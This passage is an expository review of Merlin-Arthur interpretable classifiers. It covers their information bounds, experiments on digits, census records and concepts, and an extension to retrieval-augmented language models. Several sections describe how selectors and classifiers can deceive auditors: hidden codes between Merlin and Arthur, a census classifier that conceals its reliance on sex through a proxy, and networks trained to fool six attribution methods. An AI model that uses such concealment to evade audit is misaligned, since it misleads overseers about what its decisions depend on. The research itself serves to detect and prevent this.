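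The formula uses the lower of the two classes' ratios. Measuring it would require knowing which inputs contain such a feature, which only a perfect search could establish. Where an exhaustive search is possible, $\alpha$ is at least 1.

The rest of an input can make the same feature easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme case. Every image in the first class has exactly $k$ non-black pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number $s$. Each image has a partner in the second class with the same $k$ pixels and the other pixels also filled in.

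Merlin shows all $k$ non-black pixels for the first class and any $k+1$ non-black pixels for the second. Arthur answers "first class" if he sees $k$ pixels that add up to $s$, "second class" if he sees $k+1$ non-black pixels, and "don't know" otherwise. He is always right when Merlin chooses the features. To fool him on an image in the second class, Morgana must find $k$ pixels that add up to $s$. This is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP.

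Each feature that Merlin uses for the first class occurs equally often in both classes, while his features for the second class are perfectly informative. The average precision is therefore 0.75, and the features provide half a bit of information on average. If Morgana never succeeds, both error rates are zero, and anyone who takes both constants to be 1 will report a precision of 1 and one bit of information. The theorem gives no guarantee here because $\alpha$ is 0.

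The subset-sum example requires pixel values with many digits. With 256 levels of brightness, a standard algorithm solves the problem quickly. Random guessing also works, because 20 random pixels add up to a typical target about once in 800 tries if the brightness levels are evenly distributed. On real data, too, the two selectors may have tasks of very different difficulty. Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana the same network architecture and treat this as heuristic evidence that $\alpha$ is close to 1. In the subset-sum example, identical programs would not help, because Merlin only has to pick out the pixels that are not black.

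### A weak Merlin and a weak Morgana

A weak Merlin lowers the reported bound, while a weak Morgana raises it. Suppose first that hulls and palm trees each still appear in 90% of the pictures of their own class and 10% of the others. Morgana is perfect, but Merlin misses a third of the objects it could use and shows an uninformative patch of sky whenever it finds none. The completeness error is then 40% and the soundness error 10%. With both constants taken as 1, the bound on precision is 0.46, which is correct but well below the true value of 0.74.

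Now suppose Merlin is competent and Morgana is weak. Of 500 boats, 450 have a hull and 200 have a palm tree. Of 500 islands, 450 have a palm tree and 200 have a hull. Merlin shows the palm tree on the 50 boats without a hull, and the hull on the 50 islands without a palm tree. Morgana finds only a quarter of the objects she could use, so she fools Arthur on 50 photographs in each class. Both error rates are 10%, and with $\alpha$ taken as 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 and at least 0.28 bits of information. The true values are 0.65 and 0.11 bits, so the guarantee is false. With the correct $\alpha$ of 0.25, the lower bound on precision is 0.59, which holds.

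The figure is therefore more trustworthy if Morgana gets more computing power than Merlin. If Morgana is a search algorithm, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using more iterations or more starting points. A stronger search can show that the measured soundness error was too low, but a failed search does not prove that there is nothing left to find.

Random search is one of the few methods for which a lower limit on $\alpha$ is easy to calculate. Suppose an input contains $K$ features and Morgana tries $n$ of them at random. In the worst case, only one would fool Arthur. If she never tries the same feature twice, she finds it with probability $n/K$, so $\alpha \geq n/K$. The paper prints the inverse, $K/n$, which cannot be right because more attempts would then lower the limit. With 784 patches and 100 attempts, the printed ratio gives 7.84, while the correct limit is 0.13. If she can try a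 feature more than once, as in the published algorithm, the limit is $1 - (1 - 1/K)^n$, or 0.12.

Morgana can try all 784 patches. For sets of 20 pixels, a million random attempts guarantee only that $\alpha$ is above about $10^{-34}$. In practice she would use a network or an optimizer, which probably does far better but has no such guarantee.

### How many test inputs the error rates need

The error rates themselves are estimates. Wäldchen and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the sample sizes for anchors. With confidence $1-\eta$, all the true error rates are below the measured ones plus

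$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}}$$

The 4 counts the error rates being estimated, since completeness and soundness each have one in both classes. With $N = 1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. $N$ has to be the number of test inputs in one class, but the published lemma divides each class's errors by the size of the whole test set, which would halve the error rates for two balanced classes.

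Hoeffding's margin is the same whether Arthur makes no errors or hundreds. An exact binomial limit, also known as a Clopper–Pearson limit, takes the count into account. It is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a given small probability. That probability is 1.25% here, which is 5% divided among the four rates. The table compares the two for 1,000 test inputs per class, with the same number of errors in all four counts and $\kappa/\alpha = 1$:

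| Errors per 1,000 | Bits without correction | Hoeffding limit | Bits | Exact limit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 14.7% | 0.13 | 12.3% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 5.7% | 0.49 | 2.0% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.4% | 0.93 |

Exact limits need no further assumptions, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a published result. The two differ most at low error rates, where the theorem is most useful.

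Both methods assume that the players stay fixed during testing on new data. If a researcher saves 20 versions during training and reports the one that does best on the test set, the correction has to cover all 20, which raises Hoeffding's margin from 4.7 to 6.1 points. Testing the selected version on a separate test set avoids this.

### When the dataset misrepresents the world

A larger test set does not help if it differs systematically from the inputs the classifier will receive in use. If a feature's precision in the dataset is off by $d$, its guaranteed precision in the real world is lower by $d$. The lemma combines this with Markov's inequality to cover single features. If both error rates are 1% and all constants equal 1, Merlin finds a feature with a real-world precision of at least $0.9 - d$ in at least 80% of the dataset's inputs. The published formula multiplies by $\alpha$ where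 the theorem divides by it, so a weaker Morgana would appear to improve the guarantee.

The error rates may also differ on real inputs. To allow for this, Wäldchen and colleagues add the *total variation distance* between the dataset and the real inputs of a class, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. If 5% of real islands are of a kind missing from the dataset and the rest match it, the distance is 0.05 and each error rate rises by up to 5 percentage points.

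This correction is safe but often useless. Two cameras may leave such consistent traces that a program can nearly always tell which one took a picture. The distance is then close to 1, even if Arthur handles pictures from both equally well. Estimating the distance for photographs would also require knowing the distribution, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

### The case for small constants

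Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are of order 1, written $\mathcal{O}(1)$, when they compare the bound with experiments. This notation means only that a quantity is bounded by some constant, and a constant of 6 is enough to remove the guarantee at error rates of 10%. Reporting the guarantee in bits therefore requires a numerical value for the constant.

However, the theorem's proof requires a weaker condition than a small $\kappa$. It applies the ratio only to the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur, while $\kappa$ is the maximum over all possible sets of features. A dataset may have a very large $\kappa$ because of strange sets of pixels that no selector would use. Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons to expect this, which they call a learning barrier and a computational barrier.

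The learning barrier is that Merlin and Arthur must learn their strategy from training data, and it must also work on a test set. This excludes intricate sets of pixels that separate the classes only in the training images, but simple rules that exploit a high $\kappa$ remain possible. For example, "a fish means class A" is easy to learn and would work on new pictures of the same kind.

The computational barrier is that a set of features with a high $\kappa$ may exist but be too hard to find. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies this for a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to make average precision as low as possible while keeping both error rates below given limits. The paper assumes a perfect Morgana, so its results cover $\kappa$ but not $\alpha$.

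The proof translates the task into a known problem, *densest k-subgraph*. Given a network of points and connecting lines, the problem is to choose $k$ points with as many lines among them as possible. For every point in the network, the proof creates one input outside the class. For every line, it creates two inputs inside the class and two features:

- The good feature occurs only in the two inputs inside the class, so its precision is 1.
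- The bad feature occurs in those two inputs and also in the two outside inputs that correspond to the ends of the line, so its precision is 0.5.

Under the limits on the error rates, Arthur must accept every feature that Merlin uses, and Morgana can fool him on at most $k$ outside inputs. Each bad feature lets Morgana fool him on the two points at the ends of its line. Merlin can therefore use many bad features only if their lines all run among the same $k$ points. Finding the most deceptive strategy is the same as finding the $k$ points with the most lines between them, which is NP-hard.

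Colluders could still succeed with a strategy that is only close to the most deceptive one. Wäldchen shows that if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture also holds, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of $m^{1/8-\epsilon}$ of the largest possible shortfall in precision, where $m$ is the number of possible features. In a variant, the colluders fix a low precision and try to keep the soundness error small enough to avoid detection by an auditor. Under a stronger conjecture, the factor for this variant is $m^{1/4-\epsilon}$.

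These factors grow slowly. Leaving aside hidden constants, $m^{1/8}$ is only 2.3 for 784 features and 10 for a hundred million. If the largest possible shortfall is 0.5, a factor of 2.3 still allows a shortfall of up to 0.22, or an average precision as low as 0.78. Wäldchen notes that the gap between the worst possible precision and the precision expected from the error rates can be of order $m$, which a factor of $m^{1/8}$ is far too small to close.

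Wäldchen also points out a more basic limitation, that the proof covers only the worst case. Training a classifier is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet networks learn to classify real images. Wäldchen still concludes that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative", but this does not follow for any particular dataset, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on that dataset.

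### The conjectures behind the hardness result

The Dense-vs-Random conjecture states, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain random networks from ones that contain a hidden dense group of points. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) write in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody has proved densest k-subgraph NP-hard to approximate even within a factor of 1.001. All known results on the hardness of approximating it depend on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

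In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that one of those assumptions, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT substantially faster than exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) lists this proof and a revised hardness result for densest k-subgraph, which now relies on a replacement assumption called Almost-ETH. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture is a separate assumption, and *An $n^{0.3+\varepsilon}$-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, October 2026) still uses it as evidence that another problem is hard. The NP-hardness of finding the most deceptive strategy needs only P ≠ NP.

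### Uninformative features without collusion

Even a proof for typical datasets would leave one case open. In the inputs that Wäldchen constructs, a perfect feature is always available, and Merlin deceives by choosing a worse one. In the fish and fruit example, if a feature is a single object, no feature is informative, and Merlin can do no better than show fish for class A and fruit for class B. Merlin and Arthur would learn this strategy through ordinary training, with no intent to deceive and no hard problem to solve. With 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit, both error rates would be 1%, and an auditor who assumed $\kappa = 1$ would report 0.86 bits of information for features that provide none.

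## Tests on handwritten digits, census records and image concepts

No theorem rules out a pattern like the fish and fruit in real data, so Wäldchen and colleagues looked for signs of one in images of handwritten digits. Small features recur often enough in these images that the researchers could measure their precision by counting and compare it with the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues also used census records to test whether a selector can hide what a classifier relies on. Later work replaced pixels with concepts such as "wooden" or "birthday", which made the game work on large photographs, but it did not compute a bound.

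### How the three players learn

Arthur is a neural network that gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". Let $A_c$ be his probability for the right class and $A_0$ his probability for "don't know". His loss on an input $x$ is

$$L = (1-\gamma)\big[-\ln A_c(M(x))\big] + \gamma\big[-\ln\big(A_0(\widehat{M}(x)) + A_c(\widehat{M}(x))\big)\big]$$

The first term is Arthur's loss on Merlin's feature, and the second is his loss on Morgana's. If Arthur assigns probability 0.1 to the right class, 0.6 to "don't know" and 0.3 to the wrong class, his loss is 2.3 when the feature came from Merlin, because only the right class counts, and 0.36 when it came from Morgana, because "don't know" counts as well. Merlin looks for features that make the first term small, and Morgana looks for features that make the second large.

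Arthur ignores Morgana when $\gamma = 0$, and could answer "don't know" to everything without penalty when $\gamma = 1$. Wäldchen and colleagues use values above 0.5, such as 0.75, because they want high soundness. Arthur also trains on complete images between the masked ones.

The selectors cannot try every set of pixels, so they take one of two forms. A *Frank-Wolfe optimiser* starts afresh on each image. It gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, so that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and limits their total to $k$. At each step it finds the $k$ pixels that would improve its objective fastest and moves the weights part of the way towards selecting only those pixels. After up to 200 steps it keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest weights. A *U-Net*, a type of network designed to outline structures in medical images, learns from the training images to produce a mask in a single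 pass.

The choice between a U-Net and an optimiser matters most for Morgana. When Arthur resists everything she tries, her U-Net becomes hard to train and diverges. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable, the U-Net takes a while to adapt, whereas an optimiser can find the weakness immediately. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid, with a U-Net as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. They also tested a design with one U-Net per class that always argues for that class. It was much less stable, although they had expected it to be more stable.

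### Twos against fours, sixes against nines

In the main test, Arthur had to tell apart two digits from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The pair was 2 and 4 in one version and 6 and 9 in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues let the selectors show between 1 and 64 of an image's 784 pixels. For each of Merlin's features, they searched for images with the same pixel values in the same places and counted how many belonged to the same class. One feature pictured in the paper occurs in 13 images, all 4s, and another in 16 images, all 2s.

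The counts exclude the image that the feature came from. If 12 out of 12 images match, the feature's precision is above 0.78 with 95% confidence, and if 15 out of 15 match, it is above 0.82. With balanced classes, these precisions guarantee 0.24 and 0.32 bits of information, respectively. The comparison with the bound uses the average over many such features.

The bound stayed below the estimated average precision for all mask sizes, close to it for large masks but far below it for small ones. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that when Arthur sees only a few pixels, he tends to do poorly on one of the two digits while still doing well on the other. The theorem uses the completeness error of the worse class, so poor performance on one digit lowers the bound.

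In the extreme case, Arthur recognizes no 6s, and his other error rates are all 5%. The completeness error is then 100%, and the formula gives a meaningless lower bound of −1. Applying the proof to each class separately gives 0.90 for the 9s and 0 for the 6s. The average is 0.45, which still does not guarantee that the features are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training Arthur to keep completeness equal in both classes, which would address the cause of these weak bounds.

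The hybrid's bound was pessimistic for a different reason. Merlin's U-Net had to generalise from the training images, while Morgana's optimiser could work directly on the test images. A weak Merlin makes the reported bound too low, so this error does not overstate the guarantee.

Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are of order 1. The comparison appears to set both constants to 1. A precision below the resulting bound would have shown that $\kappa/\alpha$ is greater than 1, but a precision above it is compatible with any ratio, because a larger ratio only lowers the guarantee. It is reassuring that training did not produce features worse than this bound, but the result provides little evidence about the constants.

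The test was also easy to pass with the smallest and largest masks. With very small masks, the bound is so low that almost any precision exceeds it. With 64-pixel masks, a feature may occur only in the image it came from, which automatically gives a precision of 1 if the count includes that image. Masks of intermediate size are the harder test, and the bound held for them on two pairs of digits in very simple images. Wäldchen and colleagues call for more extensive tests on other datasets.

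### Measuring the code between Merlin and Arthur

A second experiment on the digits looked for encoding directly. Merlin and Arthur trained on the digits 1 to 5, either alone or with Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues then estimated how much Arthur learned from Merlin's choice of pixels beyond what the presence of those pixels reveals. If Arthur's error rate is $P_e$ and there are $K$ classes, Fano's inequality implies that this amount is at least

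$$H(\text{class} \mid \text{feature present}) - \big[H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K-1)\big]$$

Suppose the features are uninformative and Arthur is wrong 5% of the time. With five equally common digits, the first term is 2.32 bits and the bracket is 0.39 bits, so at least 1.94 bits must have come from the choice of pixels.

Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even for small masks whose pixels revealed little about the digit. With Morgana, and a soundness error below 5%, the measure fell to zero even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors. The theory predicts this, but a lower limit of zero does not prove that no code remains. The limit also weakens as errors increase. At an error rate of 20%, up to 1.12 bits of encoding could go unnoticed.

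### A classifier that sorts people by sex

In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a company that hires only men and wants its explanations to conceal this. Arthur has to tell men from women, and Merlin may show him a single column of each person's record. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages Merlin from showing the column for sex.

They first removed marital status and relationship, which strongly indicate sex. Eleven columns remained, including sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Men and women were equally common in the 9,826 test records. Wäldchen and colleagues report these results:

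| Weight on soundness ($\gamma$) | Penalty for showing sex ($\beta$) | What Merlin shows | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | 100% | not required |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | 100% | not required |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | 100% | 90.62% |
| 0.67 | 10 | other columns | 45% | 90.11% |

The second row shows the same kind of code as the sea and sky example. Every record contains both education and working hours, so Morgana can show a woman's education and Arthur will classify her as a man. Once soundness counts, Arthur can no longer rely on the code, and Merlin goes back to showing sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty makes Merlin hide it, but Arthur then identifies the sex correctly in only 45% of cases, and the discrimination largely stops.

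For each setting, the figures come from the training round with the highest completeness among those that reached 90% soundness. Choosing rounds this way inflates the results somewhat, but it cannot explain the difference between 100% and 45%.

This experiment is small enough to bound both of the theorem's unmeasured constants. With one column selected out of eleven, $\kappa$ is at most 11, and $\alpha$ is at least 1 if Morgana tries every column. The experiment used an optimiser instead, but suppose an exhaustive search confirmed the third row's soundness error of 9.38% for both sexes. With perfect completeness, the guaranteed information reaches zero when $\kappa$ times the soundness error is 1. Here the product could be as high as 1.03, so the theorem can't guarantee any information, even though the column for sex determines the class perfectly. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 would give lower bounds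 of 0.91 for precision and 0.58 bits for information. For single columns, counting is simpler than either calculation because many people share the same value.

### A proxy in plain sight

Wäldchen and colleagues then put the marital status and relationship features back and kept the heavy penalty for showing the sex feature. Merlin now relied mostly on the relationship feature, and completeness rose from 45% to 71%.

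This agrees with the theory, which guarantees informative features but does not distinguish permitted from forbidden ones. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. Morgana can't show Arthur the value "wife" unless the record contains it, so she has little opportunity to misuse it. Education, by contrast, had worked only as a signal between Merlin and Arthur.

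An auditor who checks only whether the explanations include the sex column would approve this classifier. Reading the explanations would show that they repeatedly use the relationship column, and the auditor could then ask why a hiring decision should depend on it. High soundness makes this inspection worthwhile because it limits how far Merlin can use an arbitrary code to hide what the decision depends on. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature is discrimination.

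The proposed audit measures completeness against the classifier's own past decisions. A company's classifier, Arthur, would reproduce those decisions almost by definition, even if it had based them on applicants' relationship status. High completeness would therefore not be evidence of fairness, and the audit would depend on testing soundness and examining the selected features.

### Six explanation methods that a network can fool

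For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues tried the same deception on six post-hoc methods, which explain an ordinary trained network by scoring each input's influence. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and Input × Gradient. The network had the same architecture as Arthur but received the whole record as input.

| Training | Accuracy | Columns with high scores |
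|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the column for sex | 100% | mainly sex |
| Ordinary, without it | 75% | education and working hours |
| With sex, and a penalty on its score | above 98% | sex no longer stands out |

The last row shows the results for separate networks, each trained against one method. The training objective penalized a high score for sex and rewarded high scores for the other columns. All six methods failed to reveal that the network still depended on sex. This manipulation works by making the scores part of the training objective, whereas Shapley-type explanations can fail because a network behaves differently on artificial inputs.

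The two experiments are not fully comparable, because the ordinary network could combine all the columns while Arthur saw only one. An auditor could also easily expose the hidden dependence in another way. If networks without the column for sex reach only 75%, a network that reaches 98% must be using it. But the auditor would have to suspect the right column in advance, whereas the Merlin-Arthur classifier revealed it without that suspicion.

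### Choosing among concepts

When the features are pixels in large photographs, the players are hard to train, and a scattered mask often means little to a reader. Turan and colleagues address both problems with the Neural Concept Verifier. A fixed, pretrained network first turns each image into a list of numbers that describe concepts. Merlin and Morgana each choose a few entries from the list, and Arthur classifies the image from those entries alone.

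Both selectors receive only the list as input, though the correct class affects their training through the loss. Merlin can therefore explain a new photograph whose class is unknown. In the digit experiments, it could do this only by selecting features for each class in turn.

CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7 contain artificial scenes sorted into three and seven classes, respectively, by rules such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere". An object-based network describes each scene with 64 entries, of which Merlin shows 12. The other three datasets contain real photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and COCOLogic defines its classes by logical rules about what a picture contains. For these datasets, CLIP scores how well each image matches each of 10,000 common words and phrases from image captions, and Merlin shows 32 of the scores.

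Turan and colleagues compared their method with a version of the Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels, and with an ordinary ResNet that sees the whole image. The first two columns of figures give completeness and soundness, in per cent:

| Dataset | Concepts | Pixels | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.9 / 100.0 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.9 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 98.7 |
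| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 / 100.0 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet | 67.0 / 99.9 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 75.4 / 97.9 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 65.8 |

Soundness means little by itself. In the pixel results for CIFAR-100, an Arthur that recognizes only 15% of images still has a soundness of 96%.

The gain over pixels on real photographs is large, but some of it comes from CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. The pixel version also had a very hard task on CIFAR-100, where Merlin could show only 32 of 1,024 pixels. A fairer comparison is between Arthur and the same network before the selectors were added, when it saw all 10,000 concept values. Its accuracy was then 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic. Selecting 32 concepts with Morgana as an adversary therefore lowers accuracy by about 3, 10 and 6 points, respectively.

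Shorter explanations were less complete. On ImageNet, completeness fell from 69% with 64 concepts to 56% with four. Running the game on concepts instead of pixels cut training time from 3 days to about 5 hours on ImageNet, and from more than a day to 20 minutes on CIFAR-100.

### How hard did Morgana try?

When Turan and colleagues removed Morgana from training by setting $\gamma$ to zero, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Even a small positive $\gamma$ restored soundness to nearly its usual level and left completeness almost unchanged.

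The near-perfect soundness in the table may still be too optimistic. It measures resistance to one trained network, as Turan and colleagues acknowledge, and the digit experiments showed that such a network can stop learning when Arthur resists it. This Morgana also isn't given the correct class, so she may sometimes choose concepts that support that class by mistake. An optimiser that knew the class and searched each test image directly would be a stronger opponent.

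The selected concepts are often easy to understand. For 32 photographs of cowboy hats, Merlin chose "fedora" and "rodeo" about 30 times each. For candles, the five most frequent choices included "candle" and "advent" but also "yen". Turan and colleagues present these classes as illustrations and note that concept quality varies across ImageNet. The vocabulary includes some of the class names, although CLIP still has to recognize them in the image.

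### Shortcuts and a hundred counterexamples

The CLEVR-Hans datasets also come in a version with shortcuts, where an irrelevant property such as the colour grey is correlated with a particular class in the training images but not in the test images. A classifier that relies on the shortcut does well on validation images that contain it and worse on the test images.

When all the training data contained shortcuts, the Neural Concept Verifier reached 99.4% accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 validation images but 94.2% on test images. An ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts scored slightly higher on the test images, at 95.0%, although Turan and colleagues write that their method had the highest test accuracy in every setting. After they replaced 1% of the data with 105 images without the shortcut, their method rose to 97.1%, while the ordinary classifier stayed at 94.8%. On CLEVR-Hans7,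 the Neural Concept Verifier was more accurate than the ordinary classifier both before the same change (92.2% against 90.7%) and after it (94.7% against 92.7%).

The theory may explain the jump on CLEVR-Hans3. If every grey cube in the data belongs to one class, a grey cube is informative and Morgana has no image in which to misuse it. With even a few exceptions, she can show Arthur a grey cube from the wrong class, and he has to stop using it as evidence for the class. An ordinary classifier has no opponent that seeks out these exceptions, so 105 of them have less effect.

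### Why there is still no figure in bits

Turan and colleagues do not compute an information bound, citing the unknown constants and a problem with matching. In their theory, a feature consists of a concept and its exact value. A reader sees the word "fedora", but Arthur receives a similarity score with many decimal places. Two photographs will almost never share 32 such scores, so the precision of these features cannot be measured by counting matches. Turan and colleagues expect the bound to be easier to evaluate for encodings with few possible values, such as the one they use for the artificial scenes.

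Moving from pixels to concepts lowers the ceiling on $\kappa$ enormously, but not far enough. The ceiling is the number of features that Merlin could choose from one input, and each set of entries counts as a feature:

| What Merlin may show | Ceiling on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph | more than $10^{2000}$ |
| 32 of 10,000 concepts | more than $10^{92}$ |
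| 12 of 64 entries | 3.3 trillion |
| 4 of 64 entries | 635,376 |
| 1 of 64 entries | 64 |

Turan and colleagues tested sets of four entries on CLEVR-Hans3, where completeness was still 97.7% and soundness 99.8%. A program could try all 635,376 sets on each image, which would make Morgana perfect and remove the uncertainty about $\alpha$, but the ceiling on $\kappa$ would remain a problem. Even with balanced classes, guaranteeing any information would require a soundness error below about one in 700,000, and the measured error was about one in 550. With a single entry and perfect completeness, an error below 1.6% would be enough, but one entry can rarely identify a class that depends on a combination of objects.

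The theory has advanced less than the experiments. IOL, the Berlin research group which developed both methods, lists the Neural Concept Verifier, presented in July 2026, as the latest extension on its project page, *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. The page lists no separate theorem for more than two classes. The available multi-class result, from Turan and colleagues, compares each class with all the others.

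If Morgana is perfect, the min-max theorem covers any number of classes, because its proof compares only two inputs at a time. For an imperfect Morgana, a bound on all the data that treats the choice among many classes jointly would require more work.

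## Language models answering from retrieved documents

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can answer with any string of words. Deiseroth and colleagues adapt the Merlin-Arthur game to such models in a paper from December 2025 (revised January 2026). They study *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program (the retriever) finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. They want to bound how much of the answer came from the documents, because the model may instead have relied on what it learned in training.

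Parcalabescu, one of the paper's authors, gives an example in a company article from 2026. A buyer discovered a defect 15 working days ago and has just reported it by signed letter. The contract requires notice within ten working days, so the letter is late. Suppose the retriever misses that clause and returns only the one requiring written notice. A model may then answer that the notice is in time because the letter meets the written-form rule. The correct response is that the retrieved documents are not enough to determine whether the notice is in time.

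### Hiding one sentence at a time

Arthur is the language model. Merlin hides part of the retrieved text but tries to keep whatever supports the correct answer. Morgana hides part of the same text to make Arthur give a wrong answer. Arthur may answer or reply "Reject".

A text of 40 sentences has more than a trillion subsets, so neither selector can try them all. Both use AtMan (short for attention manipulation), an explanation method that needs only one test per sentence. It hides one sentence at a time and records Arthur's probabilities for the correct answer and for "Reject". The remaining probability belongs to wrong answers.

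Merlin ranks each sentence by how probable the correct answer is when that sentence is hidden. Morgana does the same for a wrong answer. Each then hides its top 60%. In the contract example, hiding the ten-day clause might lower the probability of the correct answer to 0.3 and raise that of a wrong answer to 0.6, while hiding the written-form clause might leave them at 0.9 and 0.05. Merlin would then hide the written-form clause first, and Morgana the ten-day clause. The method can also use single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of sentences.

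The hidden words stay in the input, but Arthur cannot use them. A language model combines information from different words through attention, which gives each word a weight. AtMan adds minus infinity to the scores of hidden words before the model turns scores into weights:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{\text{causal}} + M_{\text{hidden}}\right)V$$

The fraction contains the ordinary attention scores, $V$ contains the information to be combined, and $M_{\text{causal}}$ stops the model from attending to later words. $M_{\text{hidden}}$ is minus infinity for hidden words and zero for all others, so hidden words get a weight of exactly zero. This avoids the unfamiliar filler that other kinds of masking introduce. But the visible words keep their original positions, so Arthur can still detect the gaps.

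Testing one sentence at a time fails when a text repeats itself. If two sentences both state the deadline, hiding only one changes little, so Morgana may leave both in place, whereas an exhaustive search would hide both.

### A loss with three parts

Arthur trains on the original text $c$, Merlin's version $c_{\text{Me}}$ and Morgana's version $c_{\text{Mo}}$. The loss is a weighted sum, and Deiseroth and colleagues give all three parts equal weight:

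$$L = \lambda_{\text{orig}}L_{\text{orig}} + \lambda_{\text{Me}}L_{\text{Me}} + \lambda_{\text{Mo}}L_{\text{Mo}}$$

The first two parts are the log loss for the correct answer on $c$ and on $c_{\text{Me}}$. The third is the average of two log losses on $c_{\text{Mo}}$, one for the correct answer and one for "Reject". Setting the last two weights to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, which is the baseline.

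The Morgana part of the published loss averages two separate log losses, one for the correct answer and one for rejection, which favours an even split of probability between them. In the original classifier, Wäldchen and colleagues add the probabilities of the right class and "don't know" before taking the logarithm, so the split doesn't affect the loss. For a one-word answer, an Arthur that rejects with 99% probability and gives the correct answer with 1% has a published loss of 2.3, while one that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69. The published loss therefore rewards Arthur for keeping probability on the correct answer even after Morgana has removed the evidence for it. Parcalabescu describes a later objective that rewards only rejection on Morgana's text.

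### Fewer wrong answers

Deiseroth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. They used three collections of questions. SQuAD2.0 has questions about single paragraphs, including some that the paragraph doesn't answer. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several documents. TriviaQA has trivia questions paired with loosely relevant web pages. They instructed every model, trained or not, to reply "Reject" if the answer was not in the text.

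On HotpotQA, the smallest Llama model's soundness was 35% before training, 26% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% after Merlin-Arthur training. Ordinary fine-tuning can lower soundness because most of its examples reward giving an answer. HotpotQA has no questions marked as unanswerable, so the improvement must come from the texts that Morgana produced.

In the December version, Merlin-Arthur training reduced wrong answers across models and datasets on texts without the necessary evidence, by 40 to 70 percentage points compared with untrained models and by 10 to 25 points compared with fine-tuning. Accuracy on complete texts was about the same as after fine-tuning. Simply rejecting more often would have lowered that accuracy, so it cannot explain the drop in wrong answers.

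Parcalabescu reports a larger set of experiments that adds the 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue benchmarks and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Wrong answers fell by up to 35 points compared with the untrained models and by 18 to 20 points compared with fine-tuning. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the article defines soundness differently.

The December paper's measurement also helped Arthur. After the model produced its first token, Deiseroth and colleagues gave it the beginning of the correct answer and recorded the probabilities for what came next. A model that starts with the wrong name might recover when it sees the right one, so error rates could be higher when the model writes the whole answer itself.

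They also trained a retriever on Merlin's texts as good examples and Morgana's as bad ones. It ranked the correct document first 3 to 8 points more often than a retriever with ordinary training. To make any improvement visible, they had first cut the retriever to ten layers and reset those layers' weights, so the gain may not carry over to an unmodified retriever.

### The Explained Information Fraction

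A model that often fails on the complete text will also fail on Merlin's version, and the theorem will then guarantee little or nothing. Deiseroth and colleagues want to separate poor explanations from poor answers, so they introduce the *Explained Information Fraction* (EIF). It divides the guaranteed information by the information that Arthur's answers on complete texts contain about the correct answers:

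$$\text{EIF} = \frac{1 - H_b(\Pr(M))}{1 - H_b(C)}$$

Here $C$ is Arthur's accuracy on complete texts. With an accuracy of 70%, the denominator is 0.12 bits. If completeness and soundness are both 80%, the numerator is 0.03 bits, and the EIF is 0.25.

This ratio behaves badly when accuracy is low. At 50% accuracy the denominator is zero, and near 50% the EIF can exceed 1, which makes no sense for a fraction. The main results therefore use *conditional evaluation*, which keeps only the questions that Arthur answers correctly from the complete text. Accuracy is then 100% by construction and the denominator is one bit, which leaves

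$$\text{EIF}_{\text{cond}} = 1 - H_b(\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_c + \frac{\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s}$$

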